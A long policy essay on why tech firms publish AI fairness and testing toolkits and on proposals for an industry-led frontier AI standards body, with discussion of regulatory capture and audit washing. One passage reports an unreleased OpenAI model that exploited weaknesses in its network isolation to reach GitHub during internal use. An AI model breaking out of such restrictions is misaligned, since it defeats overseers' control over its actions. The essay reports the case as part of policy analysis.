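IBM's launch of AI Fairness 360 in September 2018 fits this pattern. On the same day, IBM announced a commercial service to detect bias in customers' models as they ran. The service ran on IBM's cloud and could check models from many suppliers, according to eWeek's *How New IBM Cloud Service Will Detect Bias in AI*. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson products, wrote that businesses could benefit from AI systems only if their executives trusted them. IBM (2018) offered consulting with the software and mentioned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a reason for compliance staff to want it.

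The free toolkit and the commercial product also shared their origins. Moore and colleagues describe AI Fairness 360 as the culmination of work that included adding IBM's bias-detection algorithms to Watson OpenScale, a product for managing AI models. IBM had therefore already paid for much of the research. Biometric Update's *IBM launches real time algorithmic bias detection tools* reported that IBM also hoped outside researchers would contribute to the free version.

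In June 2020 a technical committee of the Linux Foundation's AI branch voted to take on AI Fairness 360 and two other IBM toolkits, one for explaining models and one for testing their resistance to attack. The branch announced the additions that September in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (LF AI & Data, 2020). "Incubation" is an early stage in which the foundation helps a project attract contributors and set up its governance. IBM's donation gave the foundation control of the toolkits, according to TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation*.

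The transfer is easier to explain if IBM wanted others to use the toolkit and share its upkeep than if it published the toolkit mainly to control how people measure fairness. IBM did keep some influence. It had worked with the foundation the year before to set up a committee on trustworthy AI, which had grown to more than ten organisations by the time of the donation. But a company intent on control would be unlikely to start by giving up formal ownership, and IBM could still sell its own service after the transfer.

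Other cloud companies tie their tools more closely to their platforms. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, launched in 2020, measures bias and explains predictions for customers who build models on SageMaker. Microsoft put its free toolkits Fairlearn and InterpretML into a dashboard in Azure Machine Learning, so customers can use them without leaving its cloud. Google added monitoring to Vertex AI that alerts customers when a model's incoming data starts to differ from its training data. Customers who set up all their checks on one of these platforms have to rebuild them if they move to another, which makes switching harder.

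The UK competition authority found a similar motive in a neighbouring market. According to SOMO, it concluded that large technology firms see access to AI models as a way to attract cloud customers and sell them related services. The authority had also seen internal documents showing rapid revenue growth at Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms. Its conclusion is about the models on those platforms and does not directly address fairness toolkits, but a firm that uses models to attract cloud customers could easily use the accompanying tools in the same way.

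The sales explanation also applies to firms without a large cloud business. Meta lets other companies download its Llama models, and its free filter for unsafe content, Llama Guard, makes those models easier to use in a product.

### Reputation and recruitment

AI researchers are scarce, and many of them care about how their employer behaves. Ahmed and Jia tested whether this affects companies' public commitments. They checked more than 8,700 firms for published principles on responsible AI from 2018 to 2022 and found 125 sets. They then compared the firms' job advertisements, academic papers and patents.

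Firms that were looking for AI researchers were more likely to have principles. A one-unit rise in the measure of research vacancies was associated with 22% higher odds of having them, and a one-unit rise in collaboration with universities with 28% higher odds. The link with vacancies came mainly from deep learning, where researchers were hardest to find. The number of AI patents made no difference. Ahmed and Jia take this as a sign that the pressure came from the scientists, who tend to favour such principles, since a firm can have many patents without employing many people who publish research.

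This is decent evidence about principles, though the study shows only a correlation, and firms that hire researchers may differ in other ways from firms that don't. It is weaker evidence about tools, because a firm can write a page of principles in a few weeks but has to maintain a toolkit for years.

If recruitment also explained the tools, firms would publish the kind of work that academics admire, and to some extent they do. Ojewale and colleagues found that popular performance-analysis tools often stick to a narrow set of fairness definitions and explanation methods from the academic literature. But engineers in a hurry would probably have used the same published methods whatever the company's hiring plans. A better test would be whether firms neglect their free tools when researchers become easier to hire. Ahmed and Jia mention that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs,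 which suggests that managers did not always think the reputation was worth the salaries.

### Influence over future rules

Firms may publish tools partly so that regulators will adopt the firms' own methods. A popular tool can end up in official guidance, and a company that already uses it then has little to change.

One would then expect firms to release tools before regulators settle on a method, promote them to officials and keep control of later versions. IBM's toolkit fits this pattern poorly. IBM used regulation as a selling point, but it was responding to the GDPR, which had taken effect four months before the launch. It also gave up formal control of the toolkit less than two years after the launch.

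Other cases may fit better, but the available evidence is mostly about effects rather than intentions. CircleID's *Researchers warn EU AI rules are deepening reliance on Big Tech* reports an argument that public authorities can come to depend on the companies they oversee, because so few providers have the computing power and expertise. That could happen without anyone planning it. SHAP was included in official guidance after starting at a university, which had no AI product to protect. Whether firms' influence amounts to capture is a separate argument, which can succeed without proof of what the firms intended.

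### What firms choose to study

Research papers are a rough guide to firms' priorities, because the same teams often write the papers and the tools. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses more than six million articles and 32 million patent citations to measure companies' contribution to responsible AI research, which covers AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. Only 34.5% of the 519 firms that had published AI papers had published anything on responsible AI. Even the leading AI firms produced significantly less of this research than leading universities did.

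Most AI firms therefore contribute little, and the impression that "industry" supplies the field may come from a handful of companies. This counts against any explanation that applies equally to every developer. All 519 firms presumably tested their own models, and most would have liked a good reputation. IBM, Google and Microsoft each made several of the popular toolkits in the 2023 survey. They also sold AI to other companies on a large scale and had enough customers to spread the cost of a public toolkit.

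Ahmed, Das and colleagues also found that companies' responsible-AI research covers a narrower and more technical range of topics than academic work, and that companies' patents rarely cite the responsible-AI literature. Patents are a poor measure of whether firms use the research they publish, though, since a firm can run a fairness check on every model it sells without patenting anything.

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. By this count, the companies wrote 1,527 of the generative AI papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers had about 50%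 more citations. Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once people are using a system. The table lists six of their eight topics and shows each count as a share of the group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
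| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. This roughly fits the sales explanation, because customers complain about wrong answers and broken code, while the harm from misinformation falls mostly on other people. The counts are small, though, and a keyword search will miss papers that use different words. Universities did not do much better overall, with all eight topics together making up 6% of their papers and 4% of the companies'.

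Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to a school of thought focused more on catastrophic risks from future models than on present uses. They argue that detailed usage logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which no company wants to advertise. Their inference is reasonable, but they have no internal documents to confirm it. Their results do show that access to data is not enough to make a firm publish. Companies have by far the best view of how people use their systems, yet their papers concentrate on aligning and testing models before release.

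### Why other organisations supply less

Universities and non-profits often get grants to create new tools, but funders are less interested in paying to maintain them. One auditor whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed hoped for funders "who are on board for longer tool maintenance projects". A journalist described web-scraping programs that "break all the time" and take a lot of work to maintain. Someone at a start-up thought funders might pay if a tool's results were relevant to business performance, but found that case hard to make for "nebulous things" such as fairness.

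Public money does produce tools. *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (Ramchurn, Owen and colleagues) examines frameworks and toolkits from projects funded by Responsible AI UK, a publicly financed research programme. It looks for ways to match the available tools more closely to what organisations want, which suggests that a shortage of toolkits is not the only problem. Public money also reaches firms. Moore and colleagues mention that DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave IBM's scientists a grant to study attacks on AI. One of the three toolkits that IBM later donated covers the same subject.

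Public bodies struggle to match private pay. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but well below what leading AI developers offer.

Procurement can also favour large firms. SOMO reports that when the European Parliament wanted a model for its historical archives, it could choose only from those on Amazon's cloud, because EU institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon. An assurance tool that comes with a cloud contract has the same advantage, because an official can switch it on without the separate tender and security review that a small supplier's product may need.

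Published budgets give a sense of the scale on the public and non-profit side:

| Organisation | Funding | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million to start | 2023 |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million | 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | Up to $10 million for the year | 2024 |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | About $17 million in philanthropic commitments | 2024 |

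These sums cover different periods, may have changed since, and pay for much besides tools. Even the largest is less than Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent on land, buildings and equipment on an average day between 2015 and 2024. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres are not assurance tools and the firms' accounts do not show what they spend on assurance. A public body needs far less than €672 billion to write good testing software.

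The UK AI Security Institute has shown as much with Inspect, its framework for testing language models. The government turned its taskforce into a permanent institute in November 2023 and promised to keep funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute's staff had to test new models from several developers, so they needed software that worked with all of them. J.J. Allaire, who founded the company behind the popular programming tool RStudio, led much of the development. The institute released Inspect for free in May 2024.

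Inspect came about much as the firms' tools did. The institute needed it for its own work, had already paid for most of it, and could publish it at little extra cost. The institute also had a steady budget and an experienced toolmaker, which few universities or charities can count on.

### Which explanations hold up

The evidence best supports two explanations together, that firms publish tools they had already built and that they do so when the tools help to sell something. IBM's own account supports both, and they help explain why a few companies with large AI businesses made so many of the popular toolkits. IBM had an interest in making its motives sound respectable, but it had little reason to invent a motive as unflattering as wanting to sell its cloud service.

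Privileged access clearly explains some tools, mainly those that work on private data or closed models. Skilled engineers matter for almost all of the tools, and computing power matters more for the newer ones. There is good statistical evidence that firms publish principles to help them recruit, but much less that they publish software for that reason. The wish to influence future rules is the least certain explanation, because the case for it rests on what firms stand to gain.

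If this is right, one-off grants for new toolkits are unlikely to reduce large firms' share of the tools by much. A government that wants more independent tools would probably do better to pay public bodies or non-profits to test AI systems year after year, because they would then need tools of their own.

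## The case for letting firms lead on tools and standards

Public bodies would need years to build up their own testing, and people who want the firms to lead tend to think the world cannot wait that long. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made this case in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that progress on the most capable models was "outpacing our understanding of the technology", and that testing had to become "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He wanted the United States to set up a standards body funded mostly by the AI industry.

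Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, defends a more cautious version. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, as his model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

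The AI body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for them. Any company whose model crossed the threshold would count as a "Frontier Lab", while start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Frontier Labs would at first volunteer their new models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and would check AI agents for deception or attempts to get round their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US.

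Under an "up to 30 days" rule, a lab could comply by handing over its model two days before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule.

Hassabis also wanted independent technical experts and open-source developers on the board. The body would consult the labs on its first tests but would eventually write tests the labs had not seen, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them.

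### The argument in four premises

Hassabis does not set out a formal argument, but his case and others like it rest on roughly these premises:

1. Much of the knowledge of advanced AI systems sits inside the firms that build them.
2. Tests go out of date faster than legislators can change the law.
3. Firms adopt rules more readily when they have helped to write them.
4. Free tools and industry money lower the cost of assurance for everyone else, including small firms and regulators.

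Letting firms lead on tools and standards could mean that they write the first drafts and someone else decides whether those drafts are good enough, or that firms make that decision too. The arguments for letting firms lead support the first arrangement much better than the second.

### Knowledge of the systems

A case at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how inside knowledge can help a firm find problems. Kahn describes an unreleased model that, during internal use, received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, which the model could not reach because OpenAI had cut it off from the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that barrier, then posted the result. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the risks of such long tasks, so the company paused deployment and began developing new safeguards,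 including monitoring that follows an agent through a whole task. An outsider without access to the model could hardly have discovered the problem first.

One objection is that firms have this knowledge partly because they keep it to themselves. In a letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If secrecy is the problem, legislators could require firms to disclose what they know, and regulators could hire their former employees.

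Defenders of the firms can reply that hiring is harder than it sounds. The director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, the Trump administration had already replaced its original choice for the post, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that turns away former lab employees loses many of the people who know most about these systems.

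But Britain's AI Security Institute did recruit experienced engineers, and firms now use its testing software, Inspect. The premise is strong for models that only their developers have seen, but much weaker for the software used to test them. Even for unreleased models, it only shows that somebody has to ask the firms, and a regulator could do that.

### Tests that go out of date

Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and replacing any that have become so easy that they no longer tell strong models apart. No legislature works at that speed. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, has made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, calling it a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). The European Commission did propose the Act in April 2021, 19 months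 before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

However, a law can require developers to test for certain dangers and fix what they find, while leaving the methods to a body that can change them quickly. The EU leaves much of the detail to standards committees, which have problems of their own. New York instead wrote the formula for its bias audit into the rule, which is reasonable for a selection rate but would be a mistake for a test of hacking ability. The pace of change is therefore a good reason to delegate the details, but it doesn't determine who should set them.

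Supporters of letting firms lead reply that American agencies are not a safe place for tools and standards. CAISI's changes of leadership lend some support to Gadinis's worry about White House control. But that worry is a reason to make the responsible body independent of politicians, which doesn't require AI companies to run it.

Any such body would also have to deal with how frequent updates affect earlier results. If the tests get harder every quarter, a model that passed in January may have met a lower standard than one that passed in October. Someone then has to decide whether the January pass still counts, and the model's developer benefits if it does.

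### Rules that firms will accept

Hassabis's plan won support quickly. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it had merit. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that the heads of the other major labs agreed with him "at a high level" and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. A law that the same companies fought might take much longer.

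But companies also like rules that cost them little or burden their rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agrees AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect. Praise from OpenAI and Microsoft is little evidence that Cohere would accept the same rules, or that the rules would be strict.

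Not all AI labs want weak rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that would have the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Amodei could push for stricter standards from inside an industry body, although the other members could outvote him.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research non-profit LawZero, takes a middle position. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory. This seems right, because cooperation is most valuable while nobody knows which tests work, and the case for keeping the scheme voluntary weakens as the tests improve.

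### Who saves money

A start-up that sells a hiring model can download AI Fairness 360 instead of programming dozens of fairness metrics itself, and a regulator that wants to check the model can use the same toolkit. Hassabis proposes that the industry also pay for large-scale testing, because skilled staff and computing power are expensive. Kahn expects the White House to like having the labs pay instead of taxpayers.

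It seems clear that free toolkits save somebody money, but no one appears to have measured how much. Software is only one of an assessor's costs. If an assessment cost £100,000, for example, with £10,000 going on writing software and the rest on collecting data, running tests and interpreting results, a free toolkit would cut the bill by at most a tenth.

The larger weakness is that any free tool brings this saving, whoever made it. Anthropic, a leading developer, lowered its costs by building Petri on Inspect, a government tool. Firms can reply that many of their tools already exist. That is a good reason to use them, but auditors can do so without giving the firms any say over what counts as a pass.

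If companies fund the standards body voluntarily, they can stop paying after a bad result. A compulsory levy would reduce this risk but would require a law.

### How the plan lost federal oversight

Hassabis proposed a body under federal oversight, and the Trump administration seemed interested for a time. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the SEC.

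The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a standards body among themselves before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal.

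Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three firms intended to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the federal version had stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, cites The Information's report that, according to people familiar with the matter, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three firms to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

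If that account is accurate, it partly supports the premise about acceptance, because powerful companies helped stop a plan they disliked. It also shows the limits of industry agreement, since three firms could not persuade Meta and Nvidia to agree.

Most of what the public knows about the new body comes from unnamed people:

| Point | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea | OpenAI's own statement |
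| Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| It would start work by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| It would have no government oversight | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| It would set standards for testing before release, for reporting incidents and for certifying auditors | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
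| It might also test models itself | Unnamed people, who describe this as undecided |
| Its powers of enforcement | No public details |

By early December 2026, the firms do not appear to have announced a launch. A separate voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies came out in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation.

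李 reports that the working group had considered several outsiders for senior roles. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached everyone on its list. Its members also disagreed about testing. CAISI already tests some advanced models, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted further tests.

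The new body's reported functions cover only part of what would make outside testing effective. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the news site The Deep View that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Bogen says testers also need measurement standards, ways to tell people outside the company about failed checks, a duty on the company to fix faults, and a clear division of responsibilities. The new body would apparently work on measurement, and its incident reports might help inform outsiders about failed checks. The division of work with CAISI is still undecided, and nothing in the reported plan would oblige a lab to fix a fault or delay a release.

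### How it compares with FINRA

FINRA's authority comes from federal law, chiefly the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The AI body would resemble FINRA in general form but, under the reported plan, would have very little of its legal power.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law obliges nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join | No legal duty to join; membership rules unsettled |
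| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Approval of rules | The SEC has to approve most significant rules | No federal approval |
| Certification | Licenses people who work for its members | Would certify outside auditors |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry money, in Hassabis's proposal |

FINRA's powers depend on one another. Expulsion is a serious threat because brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so an expelled firm may have to close that business. But an AI lab that left the new body could release its model the next day. The body could write fines into its contract with members, but a lab facing a large fine might resign. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although models that reach the threshold might come under the standards later.

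Federal approval also gives outsiders a chance to object. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC normally publishes it for comment, so investors and small brokers can argue against it before the agency decides. If the AI body wrote a test that favoured closed models over open ones, an open-source developer would have no equivalent agency to complain to. Kahn notes that the SEC, which normally oversees finance, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Congress would probably have to pass a law before an AI body could have powers like FINRA's.

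The new body would have some power over developers. A bank might refuse to buy a model that had failed the tests, and an insurer might charge its developer more. Hassabis expects the status of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige". But these pressures work only if customers hear about failures, and nobody has said whether the body would publish them.

Competition law may further limit what firms can do together. Rival companies that agree to delay products or shut out a competitor risk breaking antitrust law, even if they give safety as the reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents differing views on whether existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation or whether firms that coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request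 for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks until the government takes charge. A government-supervised body might face fewer antitrust obstacles, because a public agency could check whether its rules served safety or merely protected its members.

Even FINRA, with all its powers, has a mixed record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in its first year with the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but Bennett's complaint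 is harder to dismiss. An AI body with weaker powers and richer members would probably find enforcement even harder.

### Bill Gates and Nick Clegg

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objects to self-regulation mainly because he thinks AI is too dangerous for voluntary rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him in August on the measures the White House and industry were developing: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" He fears that advanced AI could help a small group create new pathogens. TechSpot reports that he wants systems capable of this to undergo mandatory review before release.

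Gates also says that technology executives are very worried in private but play down the risk in public because so much money is flowing into AI companies. If he is right, this weakens the argument that firms should lead because of their inside knowledge, since the people who know most have a financial reason to keep quiet. But he is reporting private conversations, so outsiders cannot check how common this is. By September, several of the most prominent executives were warning about the risks openly.

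Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) reports that Gates called for legislation in an NBC interview that month and said that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". He argued that safeguards would not dramatically slow the industry. He did not oppose a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, but thought it would not be enough without other safeguards.

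Clegg said at a conference in Amsterdam that AI labs can't keep marking their own homework. His objection doesn't depend on a fear of catastrophe. A month later, in October, he dismissed warnings from technology leaders as "apocalyptic hyperbole", as Lester (2026) reports in *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*. One can agree with his objection while worrying only about everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a company has an interest in a favourable assessment whatever is being assessed.

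The planned body partly answers Clegg. If independent auditors tested the models, the labs would no longer do all the assessing themselves. But a body founded by the labs would still set the criteria and decide who was qualified to apply them. How well the plan answers Clegg depends on who controls the board, which the firms have not disclosed.

The firms had answered part of Gates's objection before his NBC interview. Hassabis wanted the tests to become mandatory eventually, and Amodei wanted a federal agency. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading labs to let outside evaluators work within their development process. Judging by their stated positions, the heads of these labs agree with Gates that self-regulation is not enough.

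They differ from him more on what to do until a law exists. President Trump has dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax", so the firms can argue that a private body is the best option available and that a future regulator could take over its tests. Kahn comes close to this view, concluding that a body like FINRA may be the closest thing the United States will get under the current administration. Critics can answer that a private body gives politicians an excuse to wait. 李 reports a related doubt from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group. That person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public worries without solving the problem. The firms' argument would be more convincing if they set a date for ending the voluntary stage, as Bengio's demand for a precise plan implies.

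## The case against letting firms lead

Clegg objects to AI labs assessing their own systems. Other critics worry about the influence companies have before an assessment begins. A company that supplies the tests, decides who may examine its systems and advises officials on the rules can affect the result even if an outsider does the whole assessment.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who need those resources depend on the few companies that own them, so those companies influence what researchers study and what the public learns about AI. Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now works at the Signal Foundation, compares this with the US military's hold over science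 during the Cold War. Her claim that the companies "control the tooling, development environments, languages, and software" of AI research is directly relevant to assurance tools.

Her essay relies on historical parallels and reported cases, so it is better at explaining how dependence can arise than at measuring its extent. Brookings supports part of her argument with the example of the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which Google researchers invented as basic research and companies built into products almost at once. Universities therefore can't expect to keep basic AI research to themselves while firms concentrate on products.

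### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, thought that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) compares his view with a much broader definition from Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under Dal Bó's definition, a patients' charity that persuaded a ministry to restrict a medical chatbot would have captured the ministry.

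Capture in the narrower sense means steering rules or oversight towards the interests of those overseen. Proving it requires showing that firms influenced a decision, that the decision shifted in their favour, and that the public did worse as a result, so it is not enough that a firm profits from a good free toolkit.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to catalogue the ways regulatory capture can happen. It lists 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to sponsoring conferences, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But 25 of the articles were ones researchers had been sharing because they concerned capture, and the other 75 came from a search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appears in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two people read each article, and before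 discussing their answers they agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35.

Some of the most frequent mechanisms, such as disregarding existing laws, aren't capture in the narrower sense either, because a firm that breaks copyright law has not steered it. The catalogue includes two ways of setting standards, through industry consortia and through market dominance, but neither is among the ten most frequent mechanisms, perhaps because toolkits seldom make the news. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot establish any effect on regulation, so the catalogue is most useful as a list of places to look for capture.

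### Three routes that need no bad faith

Critics worry that firms could influence assurance in three ways: by choosing what to measure, deciding who gets access, and writing the rules. Each can happen even when the people involved do their jobs honestly.

Engineers tend to build tests for problems they can quantify. A team with a table of a hiring model's decisions can calculate selection rates in an afternoon. To learn whether rejected applicants had any way to challenge a mistake, the team would have to interview people for months, and it still wouldn't have a score. So the team puts selection rates in the toolkit, auditors who use it report them, and officials who read the audits may come to think that this is all "bias" means.

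Whittaker sees the firms' behavior as more strategic. She writes that technology firms champion "AI bias bounties", which pay people for finding bias, and similar fixes because these present discrimination as a matter of bad code. Engineers then become the judges of bias, while scholars and advocates without computer science training have no say. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) relays the question of whether a system that did its task perfectly would be just, which such tests leave out.

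Grants can narrow the field in the same way. Suppose 50 researchers propose new fairness metrics and 50 propose to study people whom a model has turned down. A public fund with no preference supports 10 of each. A company's panel of engineers supports 16 metrics and 4 studies, because it can judge the metrics better. Together they pay for 26 metrics and 14 studies, although nobody tried to suppress anything.

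Access can work similarly. A company lawyer who refuses a researcher's request may sincerely fear a privacy breach, and a manager with time for two outside projects will probably choose people whose work she already knows. The AI Now Institute identifies three ways a company can filter research even when the law requires access. The company can interpret "researcher" narrowly so that journalists don't qualify, call a request too burdensome, or use a right of review before publication to claim that findings are trade secrets. Researchers who want access again next year also have a reason to be tactful.

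Officials who write rules for AI agents often have to ask developers how the agents work. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) counts shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on industry information among the subtler causes of regulatory capture. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that the people qualified to work for a regulator are often the same people qualified to work in the industry, which can lead to group-think about the risks.

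Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute also suspects that firms support mild rules strategically, to head off bolder ones. She points out that OpenAI's calls for regulation came with qualifiers, such as a capability threshold, that would exempt everything the company already sold. She may be right, but someone who sincerely thought the most capable models were the most dangerous would ask for the same threshold, so we can't infer the motive from the wording alone.

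### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology firms' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, so the council could shape the field without falsifying results.

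Abdalla and Abdalla studied financial ties between 14 large technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded which professors had won grants or awards from any of the companies, and which had any financial link to them, including a past job, an internship or a company-funded doctorate.

| Professors with known funding | Direct grant or award | Any financial link |
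|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The comparison between rows is more informative than the 97% figure. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the figures provide no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers for grants. The gap in the last column is about three people. Another 16 professors who had written on ethics published too little about their funding to be classified, and a sample of four elite universities is weak evidence about other universities.

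The study also didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, so it shows only that firms had the opportunity to influence the field, not that they did. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology firms intend to influence academia, noting that the tobacco industry's intentions came to light only through litigation. They argue that the incentives distort research whatever anyone intends. They also concede that most people think technology firms have done more good than harm, and that the damage from an algorithm is harder to trace than a death from smoking.

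### Audit washing

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argue that false assurance can make a poor audit worse than none, because the company gets credit for being checked and the public stops scrutinizing it.

One of their examples is the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies to get when it settles privacy cases. These assessments measure a company's practices against its own goals, not an external standard. Google's suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping law. An outside auditor who ran an AI developer's toolkit with the metrics already chosen would likewise be applying the developer's own standard.

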